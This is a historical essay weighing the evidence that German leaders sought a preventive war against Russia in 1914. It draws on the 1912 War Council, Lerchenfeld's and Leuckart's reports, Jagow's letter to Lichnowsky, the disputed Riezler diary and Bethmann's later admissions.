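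In 1988 Fischer retreated, writing that he had never claimed that anyone planned the war long in advance, "not even" at the War Council. Trachtenberg finds this extraordinary, because in *War of Illusions* Fischer had described the decision for war as already made by the spring of 1913, and the German title of his chapter on the subject means "The Postponed War". Schuker answers that Fischer had also reported the result of the meeting as "pretty well zero". Both historians cite Fischer accurately. He reported that the meeting had almost no result, but wrote about the next eighteen months as if it had produced one.

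The meeting remains very good evidence about Moltke. It is also evidence that his advice did not settle the matter, because the Kaiser heard his most senior soldier argue for an early war and accepted a delay.

### Messages to Vienna in 1913

The Balkan crisis dragged on through the winter, and German leaders now held Austria-Hungary back. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann warned the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia. He saw a distant prospect of settling the conflict on terms much more favourable to the two allies, and wrote that forcing a solution before then would be "an error of incalculable magnitude".

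On the same day, Moltke wrote to Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff. Moltke still expected a European war sooner or later, and thought it would ultimately be a struggle between "Germanism and Slavism", but he insisted that the Slavs must be the aggressors. Two months earlier he had wanted war as soon as possible, but now he was willing to wait for one that Germany could blame on Russia.

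The political scientist Dale Copeland reads both letters as advice to postpone the war until the German army had grown and the canal was finished. This reading fits Moltke's letter better than Bethmann's. Levy says in the round table that Bethmann's preferred outcome was a break-up of the Entente, and Bethmann's better terms may have meant a Britain that had drifted away from Russia. In February 1913 he apparently expected time to improve Germany's position, whereas a leader with a preventive motive expects that position to worsen.

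Bethmann's letter also matters for July 1914 because in it he acknowledged that Russia would probably fight for Serbia. Trachtenberg discounts this, arguing that Bethmann stressed the danger in 1913 because he was trying to restrain Austria-Hungary, and might have judged it differently when he wanted Austria-Hungary to act. That is a fair caution, but it is hard to believe that Bethmann had forgotten the risk by the following summer.

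The Kaiser was less careful than either of them. On 26 October 1913 he told Berchtold in Vienna that he stood behind Austria-Hungary and would draw the sword whenever its actions made that necessary, and he moved his hand to his sabre as he said it. The account is Berchtold's, and he had every reason to make the promise sound strong. If it is roughly right, Wilhelm had already promised Austria-Hungary something much like the later blank cheque eight months before the murder in Sarajevo.

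### The General Staff in May and June 1914

Georg von Waldersee was quartermaster-general of the German General Staff and Moltke's deputy. In a memorandum on Germany's military position dated 18 May 1914, he wrote that Germany had no reason to expect an attack in the near future. He saw no reason to avoid a conflict either, because he believed Germany and its allies still had a very good chance of winning a European war quickly and would soon lose that chance.

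Waldersee expected no attack. He thought Germany should be willing to fight because its chances would get worse later, which is an argument for preventive war rather than pre-emption. He was writing in the same month that Moltke was asking for more troops. An officer who wants troops has reason to make the future look bad but less reason to make the present look good, so Waldersee's confidence about 1914 was probably sincere.

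Moltke was less confident. According to Conrad's memoirs, published in the 1920s, Conrad asked him in May 1914 what he would do if the campaign in the west failed and the Russians attacked in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could, and that Germany had no superiority over the French. He is also supposed to have urged Jagow that spring to bring about an early war, although the evidence is a later recollection. Moltke and Waldersee seem to have disagreed about Germany's chances in 1914, but both thought they were getting worse.

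On 16 June Waldersee asked the officers who represented Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg in Berlin to stop sending written reports to their war ministries. Emissaries from the General Staff would pass on information by word of mouth instead. Röhl finds this sinister and even wonders whether the German military knew beforehand of a plot against Franz Ferdinand, though nothing he cites supports that. The request suggests that staff officers were saying things in June that they did not want on paper, and it may have left historians with fewer reports.

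### Bethmann's talk with Lerchenfeld

Hugo von Lerchenfeld, Bavaria's envoy in Berlin, called on Bethmann on 3 June 1914 and described the conversation the next day in a private letter to the head of the Bavarian government. Dirr (1925) printed the letter in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. Otte places the talk four days before the murder in Sarajevo, but the letter's date puts it more than three weeks before.

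Lerchenfeld had often thought Bethmann too trusting of Britain and Russia. This time the chancellor bluntly called Germany's position abroad poor. He said Britain had always opposed the strongest power on the Continent, first Spain, then France and Russia, and now Germany. He added that the British did not want war and had told the French they would not join in a provoked one, but that if war came, Germany would not find Britain on its side. Otte takes this to mean that Bethmann expected Britain to fight if Germany attacked France or Belgium. That goes a little beyond the words but is the natural reading.

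Bethmann saw little danger from France. He thought Russia was more dangerous, because Slav enthusiasm might carry people away until one day the country did something stupid. He worried about Russia's intentions as well as its strength, but he feared recklessness rather than a planned attack in 1917.

The conversation then turned to the preventive war that Lerchenfeld said many soldiers were demanding. Lerchenfeld thought the right moment had already passed. Bethmann agreed, and said Germany's best military chances had been in 1905. But he said the Kaiser had not waged a preventive war and would not wage one. He added that some people in Germany hoped a war would restore the country's internal health in a conservative sense. He thought a world war would instead greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple several thrones.

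This is strong evidence that Bethmann knew what the soldiers wanted and was not planning to give it to them in early June. It does not prove that he rejected their reasoning. Lerchenfeld was the first to say that the moment had passed, and Bethmann may only have been agreeing with a visitor. Bethmann said there would be no preventive war because the Kaiser was unwilling, and did not say that he thought the idea wrong. He could also have believed that 1905 had been a better time for war than 1914, but that 1914 was better than 1917. Only the comparison with the future matters for a preventive motive, and Lerchenfeld did not record Bethmann making it.

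After the remark about thrones, which historians quote more often, Bethmann spoke about railways. The General Staff's latest demands would cost 700 million marks, about £34 million, or more than two-fifths of what Germany had spent on its army in 1913. The money would pay for new lines to both frontiers and lines across the country that could quickly carry any army corps between west and east. Prussia had begun building before its parliament had approved the work or the central government had agreed to share the cost.

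In June 1914 the German government was already paying for railway lines that would have moved troops between the two fronts faster and so eased the central difficulty of the Schlieffen Plan. This was a peaceful answer to the Russian railways. The lines would have taken years to finish and could not have supplied the extra men Moltke wanted, but a government that saw war as its only option would hardly have started building them.

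### Two reports from the first days of July

Lerchenfeld wrote to Munich again on 2 July, four days after the murder, to report what Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the German Foreign Office, had told him. According to Dirr's text of the report, Zimmermann had warned the Serbian representative in Berlin of the consequences if Serbia failed to pursue the guilty. He had also asked the Russian ambassador to have his government give Serbia the same advice. A conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would immediately set Bulgaria against Greece, he said, and nobody could foresee what would follow. He hoped that Russia wanted to preserve the peace and would help.

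On 3 July Traugott Leuckart von Weissdorf, Saxony's military representative in Berlin, reported to the Saxon war minister on a talk with Waldersee. He put it in writing although Waldersee had asked him and his colleagues not to. Waldersee thought that Germany might be at war from one day to the next, and that everything depended on what Russia did. Leuckart had the impression that the General Staff would be pleased if war came now, since conditions and prospects would never be better.

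Leuckart was reporting an impression, which is weaker evidence than a quotation. But he was writing privately to his own minister and had no obvious reason to invent it, and it matches what Waldersee had written in May. Waldersee was the senior General Staff officer in Berlin while Moltke was away taking a cure. The report is good evidence of what General Staff officers hoped for, but not of what the government had decided.

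The two reports are a day apart. Zimmermann was trying to get Russia to help prevent a conflict, while the officers around Waldersee would have welcomed one. Within three days of Leuckart's report, Germany had given Austria-Hungary the blank cheque and abandoned Zimmermann's approach. Schuker notes that Zimmermann apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent in early July. If he did, at least one senior diplomat knew how large a risk the new policy carried.

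### Jagow's letter to Lichnowsky

Lichnowsky thought that Germany was wrong to back Austria-Hungary so completely, and he had told Berlin so. On 18 July Jagow wrote him a private letter to explain the policy. It is one of the few documents in which a German minister discusses Serbia, Russia and the coming years together, and historians have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Jagow's argument ran roughly as follows:

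1. Germany could not allow Russia to dominate the Balkans for good. It had to support Austria-Hungary now, because in a few years its ally would be too weak to act.
2. Russia was not ready to fight, and France and Britain did not want a war either. If Austria-Hungary and Germany stood firm, there would be some noise in St Petersburg, but the conflict could stay local.
3. The present Russian government was peaceful and half friendly to Germany, but Slav feeling was becoming more hostile. In a few years Russia would have its larger army, its Baltic fleet and its strategic railways, and would crush Germany by weight of numbers.
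4. He did not want a preventive war. But if the fight offered itself, Germany must not shirk it.

Fischer thought this letter summed up the German attitude "in a nutshell". In Fischer's paraphrase, Jagow held that the present was the best moment for Germany, because the struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and Russia would be ready in a few years. On this reading, Jagow was arguing for war now, and his denial that he wanted a preventive war was a formality.

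Trachtenberg objects first to Fischer's wording. Jagow's letter did not mention a struggle between Teuton and Slav or call a war inevitable. It said only that Slav feeling in Russia was growing more hostile. Trachtenberg's larger objection is to how Fischer presented Jagow's conclusion. Jagow inferred that Russia would want to stay out because it was not ready, and so Austria-Hungary could settle with Serbia alone. Trachtenberg says Fischer turned an argument that war with Russia was avoidable into an argument for provoking it.

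Schuker admits that the phrase about Teuton and Slav is missing, but says that Jagow often used it elsewhere. He thinks Fischer's summary is otherwise fair. By his reading, Jagow would have accepted localization only if the Entente backed down after a small fuss, and Jagow had made an "implicit but unmistakable" case for preventive war. Schuker relies heavily on the last sentence, which he translates as "if the opportunity offers itself, we must not recoil". Where Schuker has "opportunity", Jagow wrote *Kampf*, meaning a fight. Schuker's translation suggests that Jagow hoped for war, but the original wording could also come from someone who was willing to fight a war he didn't want.

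Both sides can quote the letter because Jagow used Russia's weakness in two ways. He expected it to keep Russia out, and he thought it would make a war bearable if Russia came in. Trachtenberg is right that Jagow recommended a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Jagow presented Russia's likely decision to stay out as an advantage of his plan, whereas it would have been an objection if he had been recommending a European war.

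But Trachtenberg's account barely explains why Jagow wrote about Russia's future strength. Jagow needed that passage to explain why Germany should go ahead even though the conflict might spread, not to argue that it would stay local. The letter therefore supports a reading between the two, in which Jagow hoped for a local war but accepted the danger of a larger one more easily because he expected Russia to be stronger later.

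Jagow was writing to Lichnowsky, who already suspected Berlin of recklessness and would have to persuade the British that the quarrel concerned only Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Jagow therefore had good reason to stress localization and to deny wanting a preventive war, whatever he privately thought.

Lichnowsky replied a few days later that the General Staff had talked of such a war since Bismarck's time and that the threat from Russia had never materialized. He argued that Russia's interests lay further east and that it had no motive to attack Germany. In his view, Austria-Hungary was far from collapse, but it could not destroy South Slav nationalism by force. He asked why Vienna did not frame demands that Serbia could accept under pressure from London and St Petersburg. He warned that nobody would be able to keep the war local once fighting began.

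He did not accept that Russia's growing strength meant it would attack Germany, and Jagow had offered very little evidence for this beyond the mood of the Slavs.

### What soldiers urged and what ministers accepted

Moltke and Conrad met in Karlsbad on 12 May 1914. According to an account that Röhl quotes in the round table by Levy and colleagues, they agreed that things were still favourable, and that on a suitable occasion their countries should act vigorously and, if necessary, start the war. They also agreed that the statesmen could not yet be won over, so seven weeks before Sarajevo Moltke did not think that Bethmann and Jagow shared his policy.

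The ministers shared much of Moltke and Waldersee's forecast. Jagow's passage about Russian numbers and railways, for example, is close to Waldersee's view. But Moltke and Waldersee wanted a war because of the forecast, whereas Jagow concluded only that Germany should not back away from one. He could still sincerely hope that Russia would stay out.

The generals had already wanted war in 1912, but the civilian leaders were not willing to risk it until July 1914. Bethmann had refused a similar risk in February 1913, when he still hoped that the Entente would loosen and that Germany could settle matters later on better terms. He had lost most of that hope by the time he spoke to Lerchenfeld in June 1914. His disappointment with Britain and Russia may have done more than any new General Staff estimate to bring him closer to the generals' view that Germany's position would worsen with time.

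## The Riezler diary and later testimony

Bethmann's papers did not survive the Second World War, so historians depend heavily on the diary of his aide, Kurt Riezler, to learn what he was thinking in July 1914. The diary and a few later recollections contain some of the plainest statements about preventive war by or about German leaders. They are harder to trust than the letters and reports of the time, because Riezler and the other writers wrote them, or may have rewritten them, after the war had begun, when they had to account for its outbreak.

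### What Riezler recorded in July

Riezler was staying at Hohenfinow, Bethmann's estate near Berlin, just after Germany gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque. *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (Geiss, 1972) prints long extracts from his diary. On the veranda on the night of 7 July, Bethmann told him about secret reports he had not seen. Bethmann said that Britain and Russia were discussing a naval agreement, with talk of a landing on Germany's Baltic coast. Russia's military power was growing fast, he added, and Germany's position would be untenable once Russia finished its strategic building in Poland. Austria-Hungary was getting weaker and could no longer go to war for a German cause. Riezler wrote that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows", and that it lay on Germany like an ever heavier nightmare.

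Bethmann also said that night that action against Serbia could lead to a world war. He expected such a war, however it ended, to bring "the overthrow of all that exists". He was indignant that the Conservative leader Ernst von Heydebrand thought a war would strengthen the patriarchal order.

The next day Bethmann reasoned that if war came from the east, Germany would be fighting for Austria-Hungary rather than the other way round, and would have a chance of winning. If the tsar did not want war, or a frightened France advised peace, Germany could still hope to split the Entente. On 14 July he called the action a leap in the dark and his heaviest duty.

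These entries support the first and third of the four claims that make up the case for a preventive war. Bethmann thought that Germany was losing ground to Russia and that it could still win. But he also thought a good outcome was possible without a European war, and he never said in these entries that he would rather fight in 1914 than later.

An entry of 20 July comes closer, describing Russia's growing demands and enormous explosive force, which Germany would no longer be able to fend off in a few years, especially if the alliances stayed as they were. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) attributes this thought to Bethmann and omits "in a few years", so that Russia is already too strong to resist. Geiss printed the German text with the phrase included and took the passage as Riezler's own reflection. The omission matters here because the phrase makes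 the comparison between Russia's strength in 1914 and its strength later.

It is often unclear whose opinion Riezler was writing down. The historian Holger Afflerbach, who wrote a new introduction to the diary, warns that report and reflection are almost inseparable in it (Afflerbach (2008), in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?*). The entry of 7 July is easier to attribute than most. Riezler wrote that the news horrified him and that he had not thought the situation so bad. He had just published a book arguing that great powers would no longer start wars with each other for gain, so the gloom was probably Bethmann's.

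Even on 20 July Riezler was looking for a peaceful way out. He thought Russia might see that it had to come to terms with Germany if Britain and France failed to back it to the end over Serbia. Three days later he imagined an agreement with a Russia disappointed in its allies. For a time, fear of Russia led him to consider breaking up the alliance against Germany as well as fighting it.

### The dispute over authenticity

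Riezler did not want the diary published. According to Brown (2015) in *Meine Liebe Käthe*, his brother Walter destroyed the pre-war volumes after Riezler died in 1955, although a few entries from 1910 and 1911 survive. The historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann persuaded Riezler's daughter to allow publication, and his edition appeared in 1972. Erdmann was a declared opponent of Fritz Fischer, who accused him of selecting entries that made Germany look good. The family kept the papers closed for some years after publication, so few people could check Erdmann's work.

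Bernd Sösemann eventually got permission to compare the printed text with the manuscript. Riezler had kept most of the diary in notebooks, but the entries for July 1914 were on loose sheets, which are much easier to replace. Sösemann also found extensive deletions that Erdmann had not mentioned. He concluded that the July entries were not the originals and that Riezler had reworked them later. Erdmann defended their authenticity in a reply published alongside Sösemann's critique in 1983, and explained the deletions in a way that Afflerbach finds plausible.

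Afflerbach thought in 2008 that the objections had faded, and quoted the historian Volker Ullrich, who had written in 1997 that the doubts about the July notes had proved largely unfounded. This was premature, because Sösemann, in *Riezler, Kurt* (2016), still holds that the original entries are lost and that Riezler later rewrote what survives. Sösemann questions when Riezler wrote the surviving entries, and therefore how much Riezler already knew about the war, but does not suggest that somebody else forged them. He thinks even the rewritten version gives valuable insight into Bethmann's mind.

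If Riezler revised the entries to protect Bethmann or Germany, he did it badly. He left in the remark that attacking Serbia could bring a world war. On 11 July he noted that Vienna intended to send a short ultimatum and to march in if Serbia refused, and on 20 July that Germany had clearly promised its support. Geiss points out that these entries refute the old German defence that Berlin had not known what Austria-Hungary was planning. The historian Fritz Stern thought the most damaging thing about the notes was that they contained no sign of Bethmann working for peace, which Riezler could easily have added.

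The diary is least reliable on Russia, the subject for which historians of preventive war quote it. After 1918, fear of a stronger neighbour was about the most sympathetic motive a German could offer for the war, and Riezler could have exaggerated it without contradicting any known document.

The diary passage predicting a general overthrow has the best outside support, even though it sounds the most like hindsight, since the Russian, German and Austrian emperors had all lost their thrones by the end of 1918. In a letter of 4 June 1914, Lerchenfeld reported Bethmann making almost the same prediction and dismissing the same conservative hopes for a war.

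### The letters to Käthe Liebermann

In 2009 the sociologist Günther Roth found about a hundred letters from Riezler to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, in a Baltimore attic. They begin only after 17 August 1914, when Riezler went with Bethmann to military headquarters, so they can't replace the July diary entries. But Riezler sent them at the time, so he could not revise them later.

In one of the letters, which Sösemann dates to 22 August, Riezler told her that people had to admit Bethmann had "staged" the war very well. In Brown's translation, he added that the war, "though not actually willed, was precisely calculated" and had broken out at the most favourable moment. John Röhl, who edited the letters with Roth, believes they support the view that Germany bears the greatest responsibility for the war.

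The letter makes it hard to believe that Berlin stumbled into war without seeing the danger. But Röhl also has to explain the phrase "not actually willed", which Riezler had no need to write in a love letter. Riezler was also boasting about his chief to the woman he hoped to marry, at a time when German headquarters expected a quick victory. He did not say what he was comparing "the most favourable moment" with. The phrase sounds like the preventive argument, but he may have meant that Russia had mobilized first, which let the government present the war as defensive. That meaning would fit the word "staged" better.

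Riezler was more explicit about fear in a letter of March 1930 to the newspaper editor Theodor Wolff. He wrote that Germany had undoubtedly "played a risky game out of fear" and had perhaps thought the game safer than it was because it underestimated Russia's willingness to fight. The letter agrees with the diary, but he wrote it almost sixteen years after the crisis, when he had had time to settle on an explanation.

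### What remains without the July entries

Other sources give some support to most of what the diary attributes to Bethmann. In mid-July he wrote privately to an official in Alsace-Lorraine that the Franco-Russian alliance would be weakened if France not only stayed quiet but urged peace in St Petersburg, so Riezler is not the only source for the hope of splitting the Entente. Lerchenfeld reported in his letter that Bethmann called Russia increasingly dangerous, and Jagow made the argument about Russian numbers and railways in his letter to Lichnowsky. Jarausch also found that Zimmermann had received two General Staff studies, one on Russia's railways and the other on its growing power, just before he met the Austrian envoy who came to ask for German support.

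In a telegram of 6 July, Ladislaus von Szögyény, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, reported that Bethmann considered the present moment more favourable than a later one. Riezler never recorded Bethmann making this comparison so directly. But Bethmann was talking about action against Serbia, not a war with Russia, and Szögyény had a reason to make Germany sound eager because he wanted Vienna to act quickly.

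The Riezler diary is the only source that shows Bethmann, within two days of the blank cheque, describing Russia's growth and his decision about Serbia in the same conversation. Without it, the claim that his fear of Russia affected his decision would rest largely on what he said after he had left office.

### Moltke's conversations with Conrad and Jagow

In *War of Illusions*, Fischer quotes Conrad's memoirs on his meeting with Moltke at Karlsbad on 12 May 1914. Moltke said that "to wait meant to lessen our chances", because Germany and Austria-Hungary could not compete with Russia in numbers. He said Germany had not acted because "our people" were still hoping for a declaration from Britain that it would stay out, which he said would never come. Fischer takes "our people" to mean Bethmann and the diplomats who wanted an agreement with Britain.

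Conrad had wanted a war for years. In March 1914 he asked the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, whether it would be better to settle the conflict early. Tschirschky seemed to agree, but named Franz Ferdinand and the Kaiser as obstacles. By the time Conrad published his memoirs, Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and he had good reason to show that the Germans had wanted war as much as he did.

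He also had a grievance about Austria-Hungary's defeats in the opening campaign. His story of Moltke's shrug partly blames Germany for them, so it deserves more suspicion than the remark about waiting, which matches Waldersee's memorandum of the same month.

Jagow's papers include his account of a conversation with Moltke that Mental Floss dates to about a week after the Karlsbad meeting. Moltke told him that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years they would be so strong that he did not know how he would cope. He saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance. Moltke was describing a preventive war, although *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, calls his proposal a "pre-emptive war".

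If Jagow remembered correctly, this is the clearest request for a preventive war that any German soldier made in 1914. Jagow was well placed to bring about a suitable diplomatic quarrel. But he had run German diplomacy during the July Crisis and stood to gain by showing that the pressure for war came from the army. In the same manuscript he insisted that Germany had no war aims except defence. Moltke had died in 1916 and could not dispute Jagow's account.

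Still, the story also does Jagow some harm, because it means he had heard the argument for war, including its timetable, only weeks before Germany backed Austria-Hungary. His letter of 18 July contains a similar forecast of Russian strength, so he had evidently taken in that part of the argument. Conrad and Jagow had different reasons for blaming Moltke, yet both describe him arguing that Germany's chances would shrink if it waited.

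In a memorandum of May 1914, Moltke asked the government to begin training every fit man by October 1914, or October 1915 at the latest. The memorandum's editor, a retired colonel named von Schäfer, argued that a general with such long-term plans for the army was not planning a preventive war. Fischer replied that, taken with Moltke's other remarks, the memorandum shows Moltke must have wanted to fight before 1917. Schäfer's objection is weak, because Moltke had no power to start a war and could sensibly ask for more troops in case war didn't come. But Fischer's argument depends on the other remarks, because the memorandum by itself would also fit a general who simply wanted a bigger army by 1917.

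### The Kaiser and Max Warburg

On 21 June 1914, a week before the murder in Sarajevo, the Kaiser talked with the banker Max Warburg after a banquet in Hamburg. *The sinews of war* (Ferguson, 1995) quotes Warburg's account. The Kaiser was worried about Russian armaments and planned railways, which he saw as preparations for a war against Germany in 1916. He complained that Germany had too few railway lines to the French frontier, and hinted that it might be better to strike now than to wait.

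Warburg says he strongly advised the Kaiser against a preventive war. He argued that Britain was absorbed in the dispute over Irish Home Rule, that France was short of money and would struggle to keep up three years' military service, and that the Russian army was probably unreliable. He told the Kaiser, "We are growing stronger every year", and said that Germany's enemies were getting weaker internally.

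Warburg's story gives some reason for caution because it makes him look good, as the sensible man who told an emperor to be patient. But the complaint about railways fits the new lines that Bethmann had described to Lerchenfeld less than three weeks earlier. The date of 1916 also makes the story slightly more credible, because anyone inventing the conversation later would more likely have chosen the usual 1917.

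Ferguson notes that the exchange is open to several interpretations, including that Germany premeditated the war. A hint after a banquet is weak evidence for that. The Kaiser often talked belligerently and then did nothing, and both Tschirschky and Bethmann had recently described him as unwilling to start a preventive war. The conversation does show that he knew the argument and found it tempting two weeks before he promised to support Austria-Hungary.

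Warburg, who knew German business and finance as well as anyone, answered that time was on Germany's side. Many soldiers and ministers believed the country was in decline, but he looked at the same rivals in June 1914 and concluded that it should wait.

### Bethmann's admissions

The liberal politician Conrad Haussmann visited Bethmann at Hohenfinow on 24 February 1918, seven months after Bethmann's fall from office, and noted what he said. Bethmann said that the war tormented him and that he kept asking himself whether he could have avoided it. "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war", he said, in Jarausch's translation. His reasons were the constant threat of attack, the growing likelihood that war would be unavoidable later, and the soldiers' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years, to which he added, "Yes, the generals".

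This remark is more likely to date from 1918 than from 1919, the year Sösemann gives, because Jarausch cites Haussmann's note itself, with its date and archive reference. The earlier date means that Bethmann, who was talking privately, was not yet defending his country against the victors. In February 1918 Germany was about to impose a peace on Russia and still hoped to win in the west. The Treaty of Versailles, with its clause on German responsibility, was more than a year away.

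Bethmann Hollweg had a reason to blame the army, because its leaders had helped force him out in July 1917. His first reason also looks like an excuse, since Waldersee had expected no attack. The forecast about two years is more believable, since it agrees with Jagow's account of what Moltke was saying in spring 1914.

Bethmann was more guarded in June 1919, a few weeks before Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. He wrote to Jagow that the policy of 1914 "borders on a preventive war", but called it absolutely false that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. This is hard to reconcile with Szögyény's telegram of 6 July, which reported that Bethmann considered immediate action against Serbia the best solution. The letter shows that the two men were discussing the origins of the war, so their later recollections are not entirely independent.

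Also in 1919, Bethmann told the historian Friedrich Thimme that the military in 1914 had been convinced that Germany could still win a war but would not be able to in a few years. He said this had "of course" affected how the government handled the Serbian question. Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, cites the remark as evidence that preventive thinking helped shape German policy. The remark bears directly on the fourth claim, that the fear of decline changed what German leaders decided. Bethmann was conceding that the forecast had influenced him, at a time when it would have served German interests better to say that Russia had simply attacked. But he did not say whether it made him want a European war or only readier to risk one.

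He also never claimed it was his only reason. He told Haussmann that an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war, but that once Germany had chosen a common policy with Austria-Hungary, it could not desert its ally in such danger. That reason would have applied in July 1914 even if Russia had not been planning to enlarge its army.

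## What German decisions in July 1914 show about motive

Bethmann's later admissions leave open whether he wanted a European war or only accepted the risk of one. His decisions during the crisis, and those of the Kaiser and Moltke, may help settle this. They are safer evidence than memoirs because nobody could change them after 1918. But people with different aims often make the same decision, so the most useful evidence is decisions that would have made sense only for a government that wanted a continental war, or only for one that didn't.

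### Three hypotheses

1. Berlin sought a continental war and used the murder in Sarajevo to bring it about. German leaders should then have expected Russia to fight, blocked any settlement, and worried that Russia might back down.
2. Berlin took a calculated risk. It preferred a local war but accepted a continental one, because 1914 seemed a better year for it than 1917. It should then have pushed Austria-Hungary forward, and looked for a way out late and without much conviction.
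3. Berlin expected localization and lost control. Its leaders should then have taken Russian threats for bluff, and tried hard to stop the war once they saw their mistake.

Fischer and the political scientist Dale Copeland hold versions of the first view. Jarausch holds the second.

In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Copeland states the disagreement as two rankings of what Germany wanted, from best to worst:

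- Copeland's own: continental war with Austria-Hungary's support, local war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war without that support.
- The one he attributes to Trachtenberg: local war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war with Austria-Hungary's support, continental war without it.

Trachtenberg's ranking suits both a calculated risk and a belief in localization, because in both cases Berlin likes a local war best. The difference is in how much worse a continental war seemed than leaving things alone. Let L be the value of a local war, S the status quo, C a continental war, and p the chance that a local war spreads. Backing Austria-Hungary is worthwhile if

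(1 − p)L + pC > S, which means p < (L − S) / (L − C).

Suppose a German leader values a local war at 1 and the status quo at 0. If he values a continental war at −9, he should back Austria-Hungary only if the chance of the war spreading is below one in ten. A leader who expects a worse war in 1917 anyway will see less difference between fighting now and waiting, so he might value a continental war at −1 and accept a chance of up to one in two. Fear of Russia's growth could therefore lead a leader to accept a much larger risk of continental war even if he still preferred the status quo.

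It matters, then, how likely German leaders thought a Russian war was in early July, and what they did as it became likelier.

### The promise of 5–6 July

Tschirschky, the German ambassador in Vienna, at first advised the Austrians against hasty steps. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* quotes the Kaiser's comments on Tschirschky's report. The Kaiser called the advice "very stupid" and wrote that the Serbs "must be sorted, and that right soon!" Tschirschky then stopped urging caution. The Kaiser also wrote "now or never", which Fischer presented as a comment about a European war, but Trachtenberg points out that it referred only to a reckoning with Serbia.

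On 5 July Count Alexander von Hoyos brought a memorandum and a letter from the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, to Berlin. Szögyény, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, reported the same day that the Kaiser had promised Germany's full support, even in a war with Russia, but had said Austria-Hungary must not delay. According to Szögyény, the Kaiser expected Russia to be hostile and had been prepared for that for years, but thought it was in no way ready for war and would think twice before fighting.

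A diary entry on a meeting of German leaders that day records a similar view, that the Russians would not join in if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. The entry is especially good evidence because it is quoted by John Röhl, who believes that Germany decided on war that week. He calls this view the unanimous position of the Kaiser, the chancellor and the army leadership. If he is right, German leaders began the crisis expecting a local war, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to start a continental one.

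But they had been told otherwise. Levy and colleagues note that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned Lichnowsky on 4 December 1912 that Russia would take up arms if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Bethmann said much the same to Berchtold in February 1913, and that summer warned him that using force in the Balkans "would mean a European war".

Copeland asks why Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1913 but pushed it forward in 1914. He answers that the German army and the Kiel Canal were ready by 1914. But Austria-Hungary's position had also changed, because the murder of the heir to its throne gave it a grievance that the tsar might respect. Either explanation fits the dates. Russia's unreadiness does not explain the change, because Russia had been even less ready in 1913.

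Even Zimmermann's view is unclear. He gave a gloomy estimate in early July, but a Bavarian diplomat reported on 18 July that Zimmermann was counting on Russia to bluff. Bethmann seems to have been uneasy about the size of the promise. He struck the words "under all circumstances" from the draft of his 6 July message to Vienna, which would be odd if he wanted Austria-Hungary to feel completely safe in provoking Russia. But he did not withdraw the promise or limit what Austria-Hungary might do with it.

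### The pressure on Vienna to act fast

Berlin wanted Austria-Hungary to strike while Europe was still shocked by the murder of Franz Ferdinand. Speed suited a local war, since Russia would have had to decide whether to fight for Serbia after Serbia had already lost. A government that wanted Russia to intervene had less need to hurry, but it might still have wanted to leave no time for mediation. The haste therefore does not rule out that Berlin wanted a wider war.

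Vienna took more than two weeks to act. Many of its soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and Berchtold said on 6 July that the monarchy would have to live on that harvest for a year. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, also objected at first to making demands designed for Serbia to refuse. At the ministers' meeting of 7 July, Berchtold argued that Austria-Hungary should get ahead of its enemies by settling with Serbia while it still could. 1914-1918-online interprets this as preventive reasoning about Russia, so ministers in Vienna as well as Berlin thought this way.

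The French president, Raymond Poincaré, was due to visit St Petersburg. Berchtold told Franz Joseph that delivering an ultimatum during the visit would make France and Russia more likely to join a war, so he held it back until Poincaré was leaving on 23 July. Jagow helped by finding out when the president would sail, and Vienna delayed the delivery by an hour. If Jagow had wanted France and Russia to join the war, he would have had no obvious reason to help keep them from agreeing on a response.

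### British mediation

On 26 July Germany refused to intervene in Vienna in the way Britain had suggested. According to *The First World War*, Berlin would not "put Austria before a European court for bargaining over Serbia". The next day Germany forwarded a British proposal, but the Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* says that Germany also told Vienna it was free to ignore the proposal. Germany passed it on to please the British, whom it hoped to keep neutral.

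This double-dealing shows that Germany was not trying to keep the peace in the Balkans. It shows much less about whether Germany wanted a wider war, because mediation would have prevented the local war too. The attempt to please Britain is more informative, because British neutrality was valuable mainly if Germany had to fight France and Russia. By 27 July, therefore, the German government was taking that possibility seriously and continuing anyway.

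Moltke had gone further. On 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, he drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops march through. But a chief of staff has to prepare for the worst, and Germany did not deliver the demand until 2 August.

### "Halt in Belgrade"

The Kaiser spent most of July on a cruise in northern waters, partly because Bethmann wanted him out of the way. He came back on 27 July, read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum the next morning, and decided there was no longer any cause for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary accept the reply but occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, until Serbia had carried out its promises.

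The British government was considering much the same idea, in which Austria-Hungary would hold Belgrade as security while it negotiated. *The First World War* objects that someone would have had to guarantee that the rest of Europe would stand by while Austrian troops held the city. But the plan would have given Austria-Hungary a visible success, and Russia might have tolerated it.

A man set on continental war is very unlikely to have suggested this. If the Kaiser wanted such a war on 5 July, he had changed his mind by the time it became likely.

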